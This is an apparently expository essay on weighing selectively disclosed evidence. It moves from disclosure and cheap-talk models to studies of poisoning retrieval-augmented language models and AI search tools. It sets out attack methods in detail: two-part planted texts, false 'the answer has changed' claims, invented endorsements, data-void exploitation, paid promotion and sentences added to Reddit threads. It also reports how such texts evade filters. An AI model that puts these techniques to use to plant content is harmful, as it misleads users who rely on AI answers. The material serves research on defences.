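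The argument weakens when the parties have limited space. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) describes a reader who averages whatever findings two opposed advocates show her, as if they were a random sample. In the paper's example, a fifth of all findings have the value 9 and the rest have the value 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants a high estimate and shows only 9s, while the other shows only 4s. If a display gives each side the same number of findings, the reader's average is 6.5, even though every finding is genuine, because the rare value counts as much as the common one.

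Cao and Sun propose a different rule, in which each study has a fixed amount of space that disappears if its owner withholds the result. Suppose each advocate has 100 studies. The first has 20 findings of 9, shows those, and loses the other 80 spaces. The second shows his 80 findings of 4. Although both had the same space available, the reader sees 20 nines and 80 fours, which are the right proportions, and their average is the correct 5.

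If each advocate can instead give his unused space to the findings he likes, the average returns to 6.5, and would stay there even if 9s made up 60% of the findings. Even the proper rule makes the average less precise than full disclosure would, because some findings are withheld. With many studies, Cao and Sun's formula gives a variance for the reader's estimate that is about 36% higher in this example.

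The rule works only if somebody registers the studies beforehand and stops advocates from adding new ones or publishing the same one twice. The open web has no such register. Cao and Sun also assume that their reader makes no allowance for selection, but in the experiments they cite, people make some allowance, though not enough.

Competition also fails when everyone who writes about a question has the same bias. Zack Davis discusses this in a 2019 essay, *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*. A reader can discount the reports of one person who reports heads more readily than tails by comparing them with everyone else's, but comparison won't expose the gap if honest people all leave out the same facts because they face the same pressures.

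### Authors who can say anything

So far, authors could omit facts but not invent them. In cheap talk the author can say anything, and whether his words are informative depends on how far his interests differ from the reader's. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this in 1982. In their standard example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely, and only the author knows it. The reader wants her estimate to match the truth, but the author wants it to exceed the truth by a fixed amount b, his bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the reader's estimate and the estimate they want.

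Suppose b is 0.1. The author can't credibly report the exact number, because if the reader believed him, he would always add 0.1. He can still credibly send a coarser message, such as "low" for values below 0.3 and "high" for values above it. The reader's best estimate is the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". An author who sees exactly 0.3 wants her to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so he has no reason to prefer either message. Below 0.3 he prefers "low" and above it he prefers "high", so he tells the truth. Her average squared error falls from about 0.083 without any message to 0.031.

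The split can't be at 0.5, because an author who sees 0.45 would then want her to believe 0.55. The estimate of 0.75 would be closer to that than 0.25, and he would say "high". The two ranges have to be unequal to remove this temptation, and the split lies at

$$\tfrac{1}{2} - 2b$$

At a bias of 0.25 the lower range vanishes, so at that level or above the author cannot inform the reader with any message. In general, the author can use N distinct messages only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, where b is the bias. The maximum is seven messages at a bias of 0.01, three at 0.05 and two at 0.1.

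In Crawford and Sobel's model, the author still wants a higher estimate when the truth is higher, which is why his claims can be credible. A seller who wants readers to believe A whether or not it is true would claim A either way, so his unsupported claim has a likelihood ratio of 1, however confident it sounds.

Readers usually face a mixture of authors. Suppose half of the pages on a question come from independent authors with a reliability of 0.8 and the rest from sellers who always support A. Each page for A has a ratio of 1.5, the same as for a passage with an even chance of being a copy. Five such pages have a combined ratio of only about 7.6 to 1, compared with 20 to 1 for five passages that may be copies, because a seller may have written the first page too.

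Lying may matter less for persuasion than this contrast suggests. In a randomised experiment, Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) found that false information was no more persuasive than accurate but selectively framed information (*Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*). A rule that only removes false statements would therefore leave a strategic source with much of its influence.

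### How well readers allow for selection

One objection is that this asks too much of the reader. To interpret a statement exactly, she has to consider everything else the author might have said. An author with 20 test results could publish any of about a million subsets, and the reader would need a probability for each subset. LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* lists Abram Demski's 2020 essay *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* among essays on evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis.

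Readers can't calculate an exact likelihood ratio for most real pages, but many decisions don't need one. In the five-of-n example, a reader who realises that the author could have run 20 tests knows that 1024 to 1 is far too high, and she doesn't need to know whether the correct figure is 2 or 5. She can also ask how likely she would be to see such a page if its claim were false, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

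Farina and colleagues used the urns described above to test whether people make this kind of adjustment. The 414 participants were students at Columbia University and New York University, and each played 30 rounds as a sender or a receiver. The sender could show one or three balls, after drawing that same number, 10 or 50. The receiver knew how many the sender had drawn.

Senders mostly showed their best balls. Over the last 15 rounds, 56% of senders followed the fully selective strategy at least 80% of the time. A minority refused to mislead, showing their best balls when the urn was red and often their worst when it was yellow. This minority made up 17% of the senders who showed three balls of 50. They averaged 51 points a round, compared with 65 for the selective majority.

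The honest minority made messages more informative than the theory predicts. For one ball out of 50, a receiver who responded perfectly could have achieved a correlation of 0.38, compared with the predicted 0.06.

Receivers became more sceptical when senders had more balls to choose from. After seeing an A, they put the probability of a red urn at 0.82 on average when it was the only ball drawn, which is correct. When the sender had drawn 50, the average was 0.64. The correct figure would be about 0.50 if every sender showed his best ball, but some senders were honest, so it is higher.

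Farina and colleagues compared receivers with an ideal receiver who knew how the senders actually behaved, to check how much scepticism was warranted. For messages with the same average grade, receivers' answers were 17 to 28 points lower out of 100 when senders selected from ten or 50 draws than when there was no selection, while the ideal receiver's answers were 26 to 43 points lower. Receivers made about two thirds of the necessary correction in three of the four comparisons and four fifths in the other.

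The conditions were favourable, because receivers knew exactly how many balls each sender had drawn and learned the true colour after every round. A reader of a web page gets neither kind of information. Farina and colleagues also note that when senders have many balls to choose from, requiring them to fill all their slots would do little, because hardly any of them leave a slot empty anyway.

According to the same paper, senders in cheap-talk experiments typically reveal more than the theory predicts and receivers trust them too much. Researchers have attributed the senders' behaviour to a reluctance to lie, similar to the reluctance to mislead in the urn experiment.

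Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, used simulated listeners to study the benefits and drawbacks of epistemic vigilance, which means adjusting trust in a statement to the speaker's competence and motives. In one of their examples, an investigator funded by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most didn't. Simulated listeners who assumed that speakers wanted to inform them learned quickly from cooperative speakers, but persuasive speakers easily misled them. Vigilant listeners, who considered what else the speaker could have said, needed more evidence but came closer to the truth, even with speakers who only wanted to persuade.

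Real listeners probably fall between the two, as the receivers in the urn experiment did. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) asked people to guess the size and position of a rectangle from clues. The clues came from a helpful provider, one who chose at random, or one of two who could mislead but not lie. The paper's subtitle refers to limitations in how people reason about both random and deliberately misleading evidence.

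Yudkowsky also warns readers against dismissing every unwelcome argument because its author selected it. Someone who has followed a dispute for years has probably already met the best arguments for her own side, so she has no reason to assume that an opponent is hiding new ones. The opponent's argument is still evidence to her. The warning about clever arguers applies mainly to people who are hearing about a question for the first time and from only one side.

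## Documents planted in a knowledge base

A planted document is one that somebody puts into a corpus so that a search will return it for certain questions and change the answer. Its author can claim anything, as in cheap talk. Most authors in the previous section controlled only their own page, but someone planting documents can write several under different names, and so may supply everything a reader sees on a question. Security researchers call this knowledge base poisoning and have measured how few documents it takes.

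### Two conditions

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who picks a target question and a wrong answer, then adds a few false texts to the corpus. In their example, the question is who runs OpenAI and the chosen answer is Tim Cook. The attacker can't read the corpus or send queries to the language model. In the harder of two settings, he also has no access to the retriever, while in the easier one he has a copy and can use it to tune his texts.

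Each planted text has to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the retriever returns the text for the target question, so the text's vector must lie close to the question's. The generation condition is that the language model gives the attacker's chosen answer when it reads the text. These conditions can conflict, because a text that only repeats the question matches it perfectly but contains no answer. The attack therefore gives each text two parts, one for each condition.

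The researchers used three public question sets, each with its own corpus. The corpora for Natural Questions (2,681,468 texts) and HotpotQA (5,233,329) were built from Wikipedia, and the one for MS-MARCO (8,841,823) from web documents. They took 100 questions with short factual answers from each set, used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question. The retriever returned the five top-ranked texts. Eight language models were used to answer the questions: PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of LLaMA-2 and three of Vicuna. Before the attack, the system with PaLM 2 answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly, depending on the set.

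In the harder setting, the models gave the attacker's answer to 88–97% of the Natural Questions, 93–99% of the HotpotQA questions and 89–96% of the MS-MARCO questions. Giving the attacker access to the retriever made little difference. With PaLM 2, the success rate stayed at 97% on Natural Questions and fell slightly on the other two sets.

Zou and colleagues also tried texts that met only one condition. For PaLM 2, the table shows the share of the five retrieved texts that were planted, then the share of questions that received the attacker's answer.

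| Planted texts | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% of slots, 3% success | 100%, 6% | 100%, 2% |
| A false passage alone | 48%, 69% | 99%, 100% | 36%, 57% |
| Both parts | 96%, 97% | 100%, 99% | 89%, 91% |

The texts in the middle row are the closest to ordinary misinformation. They supported the wrong answer, but nobody had added anything to help the retriever find them. On HotpotQA they did as well as the full attack, and on the other two datasets they filled fewer than half the slots but still changed most of the answers. Someone who writes a false passage about exactly the right question can therefore get most of the attack's effect without knowing anything about retrievers.

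The success rates are slightly too high because the researchers counted a success whenever the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the reply, which would include replies that mention it only to reject it. When they checked replies by hand, the rates in the harder setting changed by at most five percentage points (for GPT-4 on Natural Questions, from 97% to 92%).

The larger limitation is that the researchers added the texts to their own copy of each corpus, so no editor or web index could have rejected them. To support their assumption that an attacker could plant texts in a real corpus, they cite a study that conservatively estimated that 6.5% of Wikipedia documents could be maliciously edited.

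### A few texts among millions

Five planted texts made up about two millionths of the Natural Questions corpus, yet they filled 96% of the result slots. Each was roughly 13 million times as likely to fill a slot as the average other text. That ratio overstates the attack's strength, because nearly all the other texts are about something else. A large corpus offers little protection for the same reason, since a planted text competes only with the handful of genuine texts that address the same question. Zou and colleagues repeated the attack on a corpus of 21,015,324 Wikipedia passages, eight times as large as the first, and it still succeeded for 94% to 100% of the target questions.

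A corpus's average reliability is almost useless for detecting planted texts, because they do little damage outside the questions the attacker targets. Someone who checked 1,000 randomly chosen texts from the Natural Questions corpus would have about a 0.2% chance of finding any of the five planted ones. Testing the system on random questions would do no better. When the researchers asked 1,000 questions other than the targets, planted texts turned up in the results for 0.3% of those questions and changed none of the answers in the harder setting.

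A smaller example shows that a retrieved passage can be much less reliable than its source. Suppose a site has 10,000 pages on the kind of question in the earlier examples, and 80% of them are right. Somebody adds ten pages that all support A. About one in a thousand honest pages matches the user's question almost perfectly, and all ten planted pages do. The near-perfect matches are then about ten honest pages and ten planted ones.

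If A is false, only about 40% of the near-perfect matches are right, although the site's average accuracy has hardly changed. A near-perfect match supports A with probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.6 if A is false, so its likelihood ratio is 1.5, but a reader who looked up the site's record would still use 4.

An unusually good match doesn't prove that a page was planted, since a page of frequently asked questions also matches well. If nobody has planted anything, the near-perfect matches are as reliable as the rest of the site. The reader needs to know what share of the pages that match this question were planted, but the site's overall record contains almost no information about that.

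### When agreement becomes suspicious

Several agreeing passages look like a safeguard, because an honest source that errs will usually meet others that don't. Suppose, however, that there is a 1% chance that one party planted every passage on the screen, all in favour of A and regardless of the truth. Otherwise the passages are independent and have a reliability of 0.8, as before. The likelihood ratio of n passages that all support A is

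$$\text{LR}(n) = \frac{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.8^n}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.2^n}$$

For five passages this is 0.334 divided by 0.0103, or about 32 to 1 instead of 1024 to 1. A 1% suspicion of a one-sided retriever gave the same figure earlier because in both cases, if the suspicion is right, the reader would see five passages for A whether or not A is true. The table shows the effect of adding agreeing passages at three levels of suspicion.

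| Agreeing passages | No planting possible | 0.1% chance | 1% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 64 | 57 | 29 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 256 | 158 | 36 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 1024 | 249 | 32 | 3.9 |
| 10 | about a million | 108 | 12 | 2.0 |
| 20 | about a trillion | 12.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

At a 1% chance, the ratio peaks at about 36 near four passages, then falls to about 12 at ten passages and approaches 1 as the number of passages grows.

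Five independent, honest authors would all support a false claim only about three times in 10,000, so if A is false and five passages support it, there is a 97% chance that a planter wrote them. A planter could as easily have written six passages or ten, so further agreement barely lowers the probability of the evidence if A is false. It keeps lowering that probability if A is true, because ten honest authors would seldom all be right. The probability of A therefore falls, as in the earlier case of passages that may share one origin.

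With a 1% chance of planting, no number of agreeing passages can multiply the odds on A by more than 36. If the prior odds were 100 to 1 against A, perfect agreement would raise its probability to 26% at most. The limit would be higher if honest authors were more reliable, because they would then be more likely to agree unanimously when A is true.

So far the planter has supported A whether or not it was true. If people instead plant documents only for false claims, because true ones already have enough honest support, a large number of agreeing passages can count against a claim. Five agreeing passages still favour A by about 32 to 1 and ten by about 11 to 1, but twenty are almost no evidence either way, and thirty favour the opposite answer by 8 to 1.

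In *Too good to be true* (2016), Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues analysed this effect for physical measurements and witnesses. In their first example, archaeologists find a Roman pot that is equally likely to come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element in British clay is wrong 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from makers who added the element deliberately, and those pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made.

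Five positive tests raise the probability of a British origin to about 95%. Under the formula of Gunn and colleagues, the probability then falls to about 90% after ten positives and 62% after twenty. It eventually returns to 50%, because an unusual pot explains so many positives without an error better than British clay does. They call the unusual pot a hidden failure state, meaning a rare condition, invisible to the observer, in which the test result no longer depends on the truth. The planter has the same role in the calculation above.

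Their second example is a police identity parade. Using figures from experiments on eyewitnesses, they assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In a badly run parade, witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, whether guilty or innocent. If 1% of parades are badly run and the prior probability of guilt is 50%, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% certainty. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is badly run, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

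Gunn and colleagues find a precedent for this caution in the Talmud. The Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges and acquitted a defendant whom all of them found guilty. The Talmud's stated reason is that the court had to postpone sentencing in the hope of finding new points for the defence, so the statistical reading is modern. Gunn and colleagues calculate that, in their identity-parade model, 23 unanimous witnesses would leave the probability of guilt barely above chance.

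A badly run parade is usually an accident, but a planter chooses how many documents to write. If readers reasoned according to the table, he would do best to stop at about four. A single passage against A rules out a planter who always fills every slot, as it does the one-sided retriever, and so restores the full 64 to 1. But he could plant four texts and leave the fifth slot to an honest author. An opposing passage would then no longer rule him out, and the same 1% suspicion would reduce the 64 to 1 to about 28 to 1. A planter who wrote a bad opposing passage himself would make the reader's task harder still.

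### Defences that failed

Zou and colleagues tested four defences. The first had GPT-4 reword the user's question before the search, so that texts written for the original wording might no longer match. The attack's success rate in the harder setting fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO.

The second looked for text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly. This can expose strings produced by an optimisation program, but a language model had written most of the planted text, and it read normally. Any threshold that flagged most of the planted texts also flagged a large share of the legitimate ones.

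The third, removing exact duplicates, had no effect because the attack had produced five differently worded texts for each question. As with the reworded news stories earlier, the wording doesn't show that one author wrote all five.

The fourth defence was to retrieve more than five texts, so that honest ones would outnumber the planted ones. With fifty results per question, planted texts made up only about 10% of what the model read on HotpotQA, yet the attack still succeeded 41% of the time. Under simple reliability weighting, 45 honest passages that addressed the question would outweigh five false ones. But most of the extra results probably don't answer the question, since results become less relevant further down the ranking. Adding 45 passages that contain no answer leaves the planted texts in the majority among those that do.

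Two more elaborate systems, Self-RAG and CRAG, check the quality of retrieved texts before using them. In the harder setting, the attack succeeded 73–87% of the time against Self-RAG and 74–78% against CRAG, compared with 91–99% against the basic system. Zou and colleagues explain that these checks mainly improve relevance, and the planted texts are already relevant.

Researchers have since published many filters with much better reported detection. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, argue that some of this success comes from how the test texts were made. PoisonedRAG's planted texts contain the target question word for word, and honest texts rarely do, so a filter can score well by detecting the question rather than false content. Of the 21 published evaluations they examined, at least eight used such texts. In five others, the planted texts had a different giveaway, such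 as a repeated fragment or an unusual length. In one of those, word count separated planted from honest texts almost perfectly.

To see how much the mark matters, they deleted only the question from the original PoisonedRAG texts. Their rebuilt version of RAGuard, a published filter, based on its description, missed 19% of the texts before the deletion and 76% after it. The retriever still returned 93% of the shortened texts for their target questions, so the texts were evidently still a threat. That figure is well above the 48% in Zou and colleagues' own test of false passages alone, presumably because the two set-ups count different numbers of results.

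Kumar and Sahaym built a learned filter but don't claim it as a defence. They report that an attacker who knew how it worked got 97.7% of his documents past it. They also note that 12 of the 21 evaluations give no false-alarm rate at the setting the filter would use in practice. This makes the detection rates hard to interpret, because a filter that rejects every document also catches every planted one. Some rules for weighing passages, which a later section covers, do better than these filters, though only in part.

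### One text against several

Five planted texts can outvote the honest ones in a list of five, but a single planted text seems likely to be harmless. If each passage has a reliability of 0.8, one passage for A and four against leave odds of 64 to 1 against A. Allowing for a 1% chance that the passage for A was planted hardly changes these odds, because the other four passages largely determine them.

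In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) planted one text per question in the knowledge base. They used three question sets and retrieved five texts for each question. With four models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo), two versions of their attack produced the chosen wrong answer for 84% to 98% of the questions. Another attack, PoisonedRAG, succeeded for 48% to 83% when they limited it to one text per question.

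Part of the explanation is that often only a few of the retrieved texts support the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues took 50 Natural Questions and had a model judge how many of the top five texts supported the correct answer when nobody had planted anything. Most questions had fewer than three such texts, and only a few had as many as four. A planted text therefore often competes with only one or two texts that support the correct answer, and its odds against one are even.

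The content of the text explains the rest. A PoisonedRAG text states the wrong answer and omits the right one. The text in this attack also names the right answer, but says it is out of date and has been replaced by the attacker's answer. This difference affects how well each attack survives a defence that looks for agreement by adding more passages with the correct answer. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, the defence cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG with one text from 69% to 14%, but cut the rates of the two versions of the new attack only from 97% to 80% and from 95% to 81%.

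Extra correct passages help so little because the planted text claims that the answer changed recently, which would explain why older pages disagree with it. If the answer really had changed last month, a search would also return many older pages with the old answer and one recent page with the new one. Counting the older pages therefore doesn't help distinguish a genuine change from a false report of one.

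The odds that a report of a changed answer is genuine depend on how common real changes and planted reports are. Suppose the answers to 5% of questions of some kind have changed in the past year, and a page reports each change. Suppose also that planters have added a false report of a change for 1% of the other questions. The odds that such a report is genuine are then 0.05 to 0.0095, or about 5 to 1 in its favour, however many older pages contradict it. If planters have reached 20% of the other questions, the odds are nearly 4 to 1 against it. Some facts, such as where a battle took place, can't change, so the reader should ignore any report that they have.

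A majority vote would resist the attack, but it would also reject the first true report of every real change, including the page that first named PayPal's new chief executive. A rule that always prefers the newest page would accept those reports, but it would also accept every planted page. Neither rule takes into account that some answers change often and others never do.

A cruder attack would be to tell the language model to ignore all other sources, but this is easier to catch. Zhang and colleagues had a language model check the retrieved texts for attacks. It flagged 95% of texts that gave the model direct orders and only 1% of harmless ones. With the new attack, it flagged 10% of the planted texts and 20% of the harmless ones, which is worse than chance. The new attack's planted texts contained only false claims and no orders, so a detector can't recognize them as attacks unless it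 knows the truth.

Another single-text attack makes the planted document look better than its rivals. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models write a self-contained text that covers every part of a complicated question, then add the endorsement of a suitable institution and a recent date. They report that this produced the attacker's answer for 87.0% of questions on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS-MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions, averaged over GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models and DeepSeek-V3. PoisonedRAG with a single text averaged 60%, 45% and 56%. Rewording the users' questions made almost no difference.

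A separate experiment isolated the effect of the endorsement and the date. The researchers took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without searching and gave the models false and authentic documents in varying proportions. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer when the false documents were plain and when they carried signs of authority.

| Share of documents that were authentic | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
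|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% → 72% | 41% → 55% | 18% → 56% |
| 67% | 15% → 52% | 16% → 40% | 8% → 44% |
| 75% | 8% → 47% | 17% → 43% | 3% → 46% |

With plain documents, the models roughly counted votes, and they became harder to mislead as the majority of authentic documents grew. That majority protected them much less when planted documents included invented endorsements. GPT-4o had been the hardest of the three models to mislead, but with endorsements it was about as easy to mislead as the others. An anonymous author can easily invent an endorsement, and the models could not check it, so a planter would include one whether or not the claim was true. The endorsements should therefore have changed the odds that the claim was true very little.

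Chang and colleagues found that the attack was less successful against two RAG systems designed to cope with unreliable texts. InstructRAG, which has the model reason about which texts support an answer, cut its average success from 78–87% to 39–46%. AstuteRAG, which compares the texts with what the model already knows, cut it to 29–41%. Chang and colleagues stress that the attack still generally beat older ones against both systems. With GPT-3.5, success also fell from 74–90% to 54–61% when three rounds of related conversation preceded the question. The researchers suspect that the conversation contained support for the right answer.

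### How far the results carry over

Most of the models in these three studies date from 2024 or earlier, and the newest is a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. The success rates may differ for current models.

Greater capability doesn't reliably protect a model. In *One Shot Dominance*, the attack succeeded slightly more often against the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 than against the 8-billion one on all three question sets (86% vs. 85%, 85% vs. 79% and 81% vs. 76%). Gaps this small could be chance, but the larger model was no harder to mislead. One plausible reason is that a weak model often fails to extract any answer from its documents, including the planted one. Capability helps a model both follow a misleading text and notice that something is wrong, and which effect is stronger probably depends on the attack.

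Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) reached a similar view in *DenialRAG*, using an attack that plants a single document naming the right answer and explicitly denying it. This attack was the most successful on all three question sets against Mistral-7B, but other attacks did better against some other models. The researchers conclude that the risk cannot be characterised by testing only one attack or one model. A low success rate for one attack on one new model is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe, especially as new single-document attacks, such as *ToxicRAG* (2026), keep appearing.

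Results for one corpus may not hold for another. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) treats the subject matter of the corpus as the main security variable and notes that the RAGuard filter has limited effect on technical documents. Kumar and Sahaym found that a perplexity filter missed all of the original PoisonedRAG texts for Natural Questions, but only 6% of the texts they produced with the same method for a medical corpus. They attribute the difference to the corpora and to the language models that wrote the texts.

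Nearly all of these tests used one search followed by one answer, whereas many current systems let a model search repeatedly. *Architecture Matters* (2026) compares different designs and states that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had previously tested such attacks on agentic systems. At least one small test came earlier, however, in the published PoisonedRAG paper. Zou and colleagues let an agent choose its own searches and keep searching until it was ready to answer, and the attack succeeded for 72% of questions from Natural Questions, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS-MARCO.

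These rates are well below the 91–99% for the fixed procedure. An agent words its own queries, so texts written to match the user's question may match the agent's searches less well. It can also keep searching after it finds a planted text, and may then find a genuine one. But a planted text found early can shape the agent's next query, and an agent that searches for the planted answer by name will tend to find the other texts that the same person planted.

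## Planted and promotional pages in deployed AI search

In the laboratory studies, researchers put the attacker's documents directly into their own copy of the corpus. Someone who wants to change the answers people get from ChatGPT or Google has to publish a page, get a search engine to index it, and have it outrank other pages on the question. Several research groups have now tried this on live products, and they succeeded most often on topics that nobody else had written about.

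### Data voids

A data void is a search term or question on which little or no content exists. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) describes five ways voids arise, following earlier work on search engines by Golebiewski and boyd. Some open by themselves, as when searches about an accident peak before reporters have established any facts, or when people stop writing new pages that use a term because it has gone out of fashion.

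Interested parties can create the other kinds by coining a term, renaming a familiar thing so that searches for the new name miss existing pages, or spreading a conspiracy theory in loaded wording that no reputable page uses. Guerra and colleagues imagine someone who recommends a made-up supplement called Ulvexa on a parents' forum and urges others to look it up. A parent who does so believes she is checking the claim independently, but the seller chose her search term and wrote every page it returns.

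A void can produce one-sided results even when the retriever has no preference for either side. In the earlier examples, 80% of the pages on a question opposed A if A was false. This is plausible for a question like whether zinc shortens colds, because people write about it whatever the answer is. But nobody publishes an article to say that a particular village did not fall on a particular day. If the claim is false, the only pages about it come from the people who make it, so all five pages retrieved support A. All five would also support A if it were true, so their agreement is almost no evidence for A.

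The useful evidence is the absence of independent reports. Suppose independent monitors would report a real capture of the village 70% of the time and would never report a false one. If a search finds only the claimant's pages, the odds that the claim is true are multiplied by 0.3, so even odds become about 1 to 3. The maths teacher's silence about James's talent for maths was evidence for the same reason.

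This inference requires that the search would have found an independent report if one existed. According to the American think tank FDD (2026), reputable outlets in democratic countries usually sit behind paywalls or block AI crawlers, while Russian, Chinese, Turkish and Qatari state media are freely available. If the system can read only half of the independent reports, their absence from the results multiplies the odds by 0.65 instead of 0.3. A question can therefore be a data void for an AI search engine even when newspaper subscribers can easily find the answer.

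### Invented topics on the live web

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain showed that planting a claim in chatbot answers takes little effort. He published an invented ranking that named him the best hot-dog eater in journalism, and chatbots repeated it. There were no competing rankings. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* presents his experiment as one example of generative engine optimisation (GEO), the business of getting pages into AI answers. Companies selling hair transplants and cannabis gummies use similar methods.

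Google told the BBC that it was working on the problem and that its AI overviews were 99% free of spam. Even if true, this figure is weak evidence about data voids, because the spam may be concentrated on a few questions, as it is in a poisoned corpus. BGR reports that Google also said roughly 15% of searches in 2025 had never been made before, so unusual questions are common.

Guerra and colleagues ran a larger test. They invented 56 harmless topics, such as a claim that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, and published one page about each. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. The planted page showed up in 31% of cases, nearly always as a cited source. Only 26.8% of the answers that cited or used a planted page included a warning. They found no evidence that the model or the user's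 tone made a large difference, although sceptical questions slightly reduced the success rate.

How they hosted the page mattered much more. They put 20 pages on a website more than six years old, 21 on new websites that they submitted to Google by hand, and 15 on new websites that they left for search engines to find. Pages in the first two groups succeeded in 42.3% of cases. Since these groups made up 41 of the 56 pages, they account for the entire 31%, so pages in the third group almost never appeared. An attacker can avoid this problem by filling in a form to submit a new website to Google.

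Guerra and colleagues decided how to write their pages by examining which pages ChatGPT retrieved for a set of difficult benchmark questions. Pages that used technical terms accurately had about 2.3 times the odds of retrieval, and pages with statistics near the top had about 2.1 times the odds. Pages with fluent prose or keyword stuffing had lower odds. These correlations come from a single product, but they are unfortunate because someone who invents a topic can also invent statistics about it.

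Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, posted on sites that AI search tools already cited. In March 2026, they put 120 questions to ten of these tools, four mainly for the English-language web and six for the Chinese, and recorded 17,211 citations. On the tool with the most concentrated citations, 20 domains received 70.8% of them. Many of the frequently cited domains let anyone post. The team tried 22 such platforms and rated 15 as having low or medium barriers to joining and posting.

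They then used ordinary accounts to publish articles on three topics: a fictional concept called the Cactus Gravity Protocol, a fictional keyboard, and the real question of whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. They included invented names and numbers so that they could recognise the articles' content in answers. Every day for a week, they asked each tool the same five questions about each topic.

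Eight of the ten tools cited the invented concept. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* gives the figures for the four English-web tools:

| Tool | Answers that linked to a planted post | Answers that repeated a planted detail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 30 of 32 | 53% |
| Google AI | 15 of 33 | 6% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 35 | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 7 of 20 | 10% |

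The first column overstates how often a user would have seen the posts during the week, because each tool's count starts on the day it first cited one. ChatGPT's 20 answers cover only the last four days. If it answered all 35 questions that week, its rate drops from 35% to 20%. The second column shows that a tool can cite a page without using much of its content.

Posts on the other two topics were mostly not cited. Among the English-web tools, only Perplexity cited a post on junior programmers, in 11.4% of its answers, and none cited a post on the keyboard. The programming posts had to compete with plenty of existing discussion. But the keyboard was as fictional as the Cactus Gravity Protocol, and none of the tools could give an informative answer about it before the posts went up. Perhaps the tools answered from pages on real keyboards instead. The topics differed in several ways, so the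 experiment can't show why these two did worse.

However, a researcher got ChatGPT to recommend a fake brand of deodorant over real ones, according to Marketplace. Liu and colleagues also tested ten more made-up topics, with one post each on three platforms. For nine of the topics, at least one tool cited a post or repeated a planted detail.

The choice of platform seemed to matter more than the number of posts. For five little-known holiday destinations, Liu and colleagues published one article on a platform that the tools often cited and matching articles on one that they rarely cited. The article on the often-cited platform always appeared first. The other platform needed at least 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site got no citation within a week. By contrast, Guerra and colleagues succeeded with their own websites, perhaps because their invented topics had even less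 competition.

How often AI search tools cite a platform reveals little about who wrote a particular post. A system that learns to trust a domain from its older content will also trust new posts from anyone who opens an account there. Companies also sell promotion aimed at these tools. Liu and colleagues paid a GEO company $14 to promote a fabricated research topic, and within 28 minutes it had published 13 posts on five platforms. The Chinese tool Doubao cited one of them within an hour. This was a single purchase, so it shows that the service can work but not how often.

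### Adding a sentence to a page that agents already read

An attacker can also add text to a page that already ranks well, instead of trying to get a new page to rank. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied this with deep-research agents, which run many searches for one question and write a long report. Across 176 questions in 11 topic groups, 17–23% of the pages that three open agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, such as Reddit, and the same few pages kept coming back. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions about comparing products.

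In one example, the attacker adds a sentence to a Reddit thread about Austin restaurants, recommending a fictional one called Sol Azteca. The agent's report then highly recommends Sol Azteca alongside real restaurants and cites the thread. The attacker doesn't need to know how the user will word the question or which searches the agent will run.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov ran real searches and altered the results before the agents saw them, so they posted nothing on the live web. When they added as few as 13 words to one page's snippet, the altered text reached the agent in 57–76% of runs. In those runs, 38–51% of the reports mentioned the attacker's product. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall rate of very roughly 20–40%. When the agents read whole threads, in which the added text made up at most 4% of the words, 30–53% of the reports still mentioned the product once the text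 had reached the agent. On 460 questions about dietary supplements adapted from Reddit, altering one page led the agents to recommend a fake compound 10% of the time.

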